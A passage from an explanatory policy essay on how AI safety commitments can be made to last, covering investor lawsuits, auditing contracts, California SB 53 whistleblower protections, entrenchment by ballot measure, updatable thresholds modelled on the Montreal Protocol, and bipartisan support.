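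Investors have recovered money by suing over a company's safety claims. After an explosion killed 29 men at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and its new owner agreed to pay $265 million. The settlement compensated people who had lost money on the shares, not the miners' families. Such a suit also depends on a fall in the share price, which may come only after the accident the safeguard was meant to prevent.

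Securities law has much the same gap as SB 53, since a lab can drop a safeguard as long as it tells investors. The law may even give labs a reason to promise less, because a vague statement is harder to prove false. But lawsuits by private investors are one of the few forms of enforcement that don't depend on who wins elections.

#### Contracts

BMW's agreement with California showed that a contract can outlast a change in federal policy. A hospital's contract with a lab could similarly require 90 days' notice before the lab removes a safeguard, and a refund if the lab doesn't give that notice. But the lab and the hospital could agree to drop the clause, and nobody else could object.

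Another weakness of contracts with auditors is that the lab usually writes the terms. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were. An auditing contract would constrain the lab more if the auditor could choose what to examine, publish its findings without the lab's approval, and tell a regulator if the lab ended the contract early.

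#### Staff reports

Employees are often the first to know that a lab has broken a commitment. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

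SB 53's whistleblower protections are the only part of the law that private individuals can enforce, so an employee can sue even if the attorney general loses interest in AI. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee wins, the court can make the lab pay their legal fees.

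The rules are weak because they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed contractors from coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics complained such changes weakened the safeguards they had wanted.

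### The case against entrenchment

*Entrenchment* means designing a policy so that later office-holders find it hard to undo. A US legislature can't simply forbid its successors to repeal a law. One alternative is to pass the law by ballot measure, as California's voters can. The state legislature can't amend such a law without another public vote unless the measure allows it. Proposition 24, a privacy law that Californians passed in 2020, allows only amendments that further the law's purpose. If an AI safety law followed that model, the legislature could strengthen it on its own but would need voters' approval to weaken it.

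Companies can use the same device. Proposition 22, which voters passed on the same day, let ride-hailing firms treat their drivers as independent contractors and could be amended only by a seven-eighths majority. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on the campaign. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. If it had survived, it would have limited state governments until 2035, including ones that voters had not yet elected.

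The democratic objection to entrenchment is that a party that loses an election should not keep governing through rules its opponents can't change, especially when the winners campaigned on the subject. Supporters of strict AI rules may find this unpersuasive while they expect to write the rules, but their opponents can entrench rules too.

Early rules may also be wrong. Scott Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act too soon and leave society exposed if they wait. Rules can also go out of date quickly. SB 53's definition of a critical incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened about seven months after the law took effect. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed computing threshold will miss powerful models that are trained more efficiently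 and will continue to cover old ones that no longer matter.

A good counterargument comes from SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, after members of Congress had called the risks hypothetical. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the OpenAI attack. Even if he is right, this supports acting early rather than making the first version permanent.

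### Fixing the procedure and leaving the numbers open

Lawmakers can make the duty to assess and report risks hard to repeal, while letting a technical body update the thresholds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, works this way. A two-thirds majority of its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without a new treaty. The original treaty required members only to cut the main chemicals by half by the end of the 1990s, but within five years they had agreed that rich countries would phase them out by 1996.

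California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the Act's definitions every year from January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office has more power, which makes its rules easier to update but also to weaken. A law could let an agency raise a standard quickly but require a longer process to lower it.

A lab could owe the public similar notice. If it had to announce any weakening of its commitments 60 days ahead, it could no longer lower a standard in the week before releasing a model that failed to meet it. Outsiders would have time to object, and an emergency exception could let the lab immediately change safeguards that turned out to be harmful. There is little evidence yet on how much a duty to explain changes behaviour. Researchers could start to gather it by repeating Zhu's count of weakened commitments on frameworks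 published since January 2026.

Review dates need careful drafting. If a law stays in force unless legislators change it, a review gives them a chance to correct mistakes. If the law expires on a set date, opponents have the advantage because they only have to block renewal. Congress set the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons to expire after ten years, and did not renew it in 2004. An AI rule that expires in early 2029 would come up for renewal just as a new president takes office.

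Support from both parties is probably the best protection, though getting it usually means accepting a less strict law. Maltzman and Shipan's work suggests that future majorities are more likely to reopen divisive laws. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists only Democratic sponsors. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act amendments by 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki, but those amendments made the Act milder, so some members who voted for them may have disliked the original.

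Pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack has come from both parties. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have proposed a bill with stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Republican votes for that bill would be a better sign that it will last than the size of its Democratic majority.
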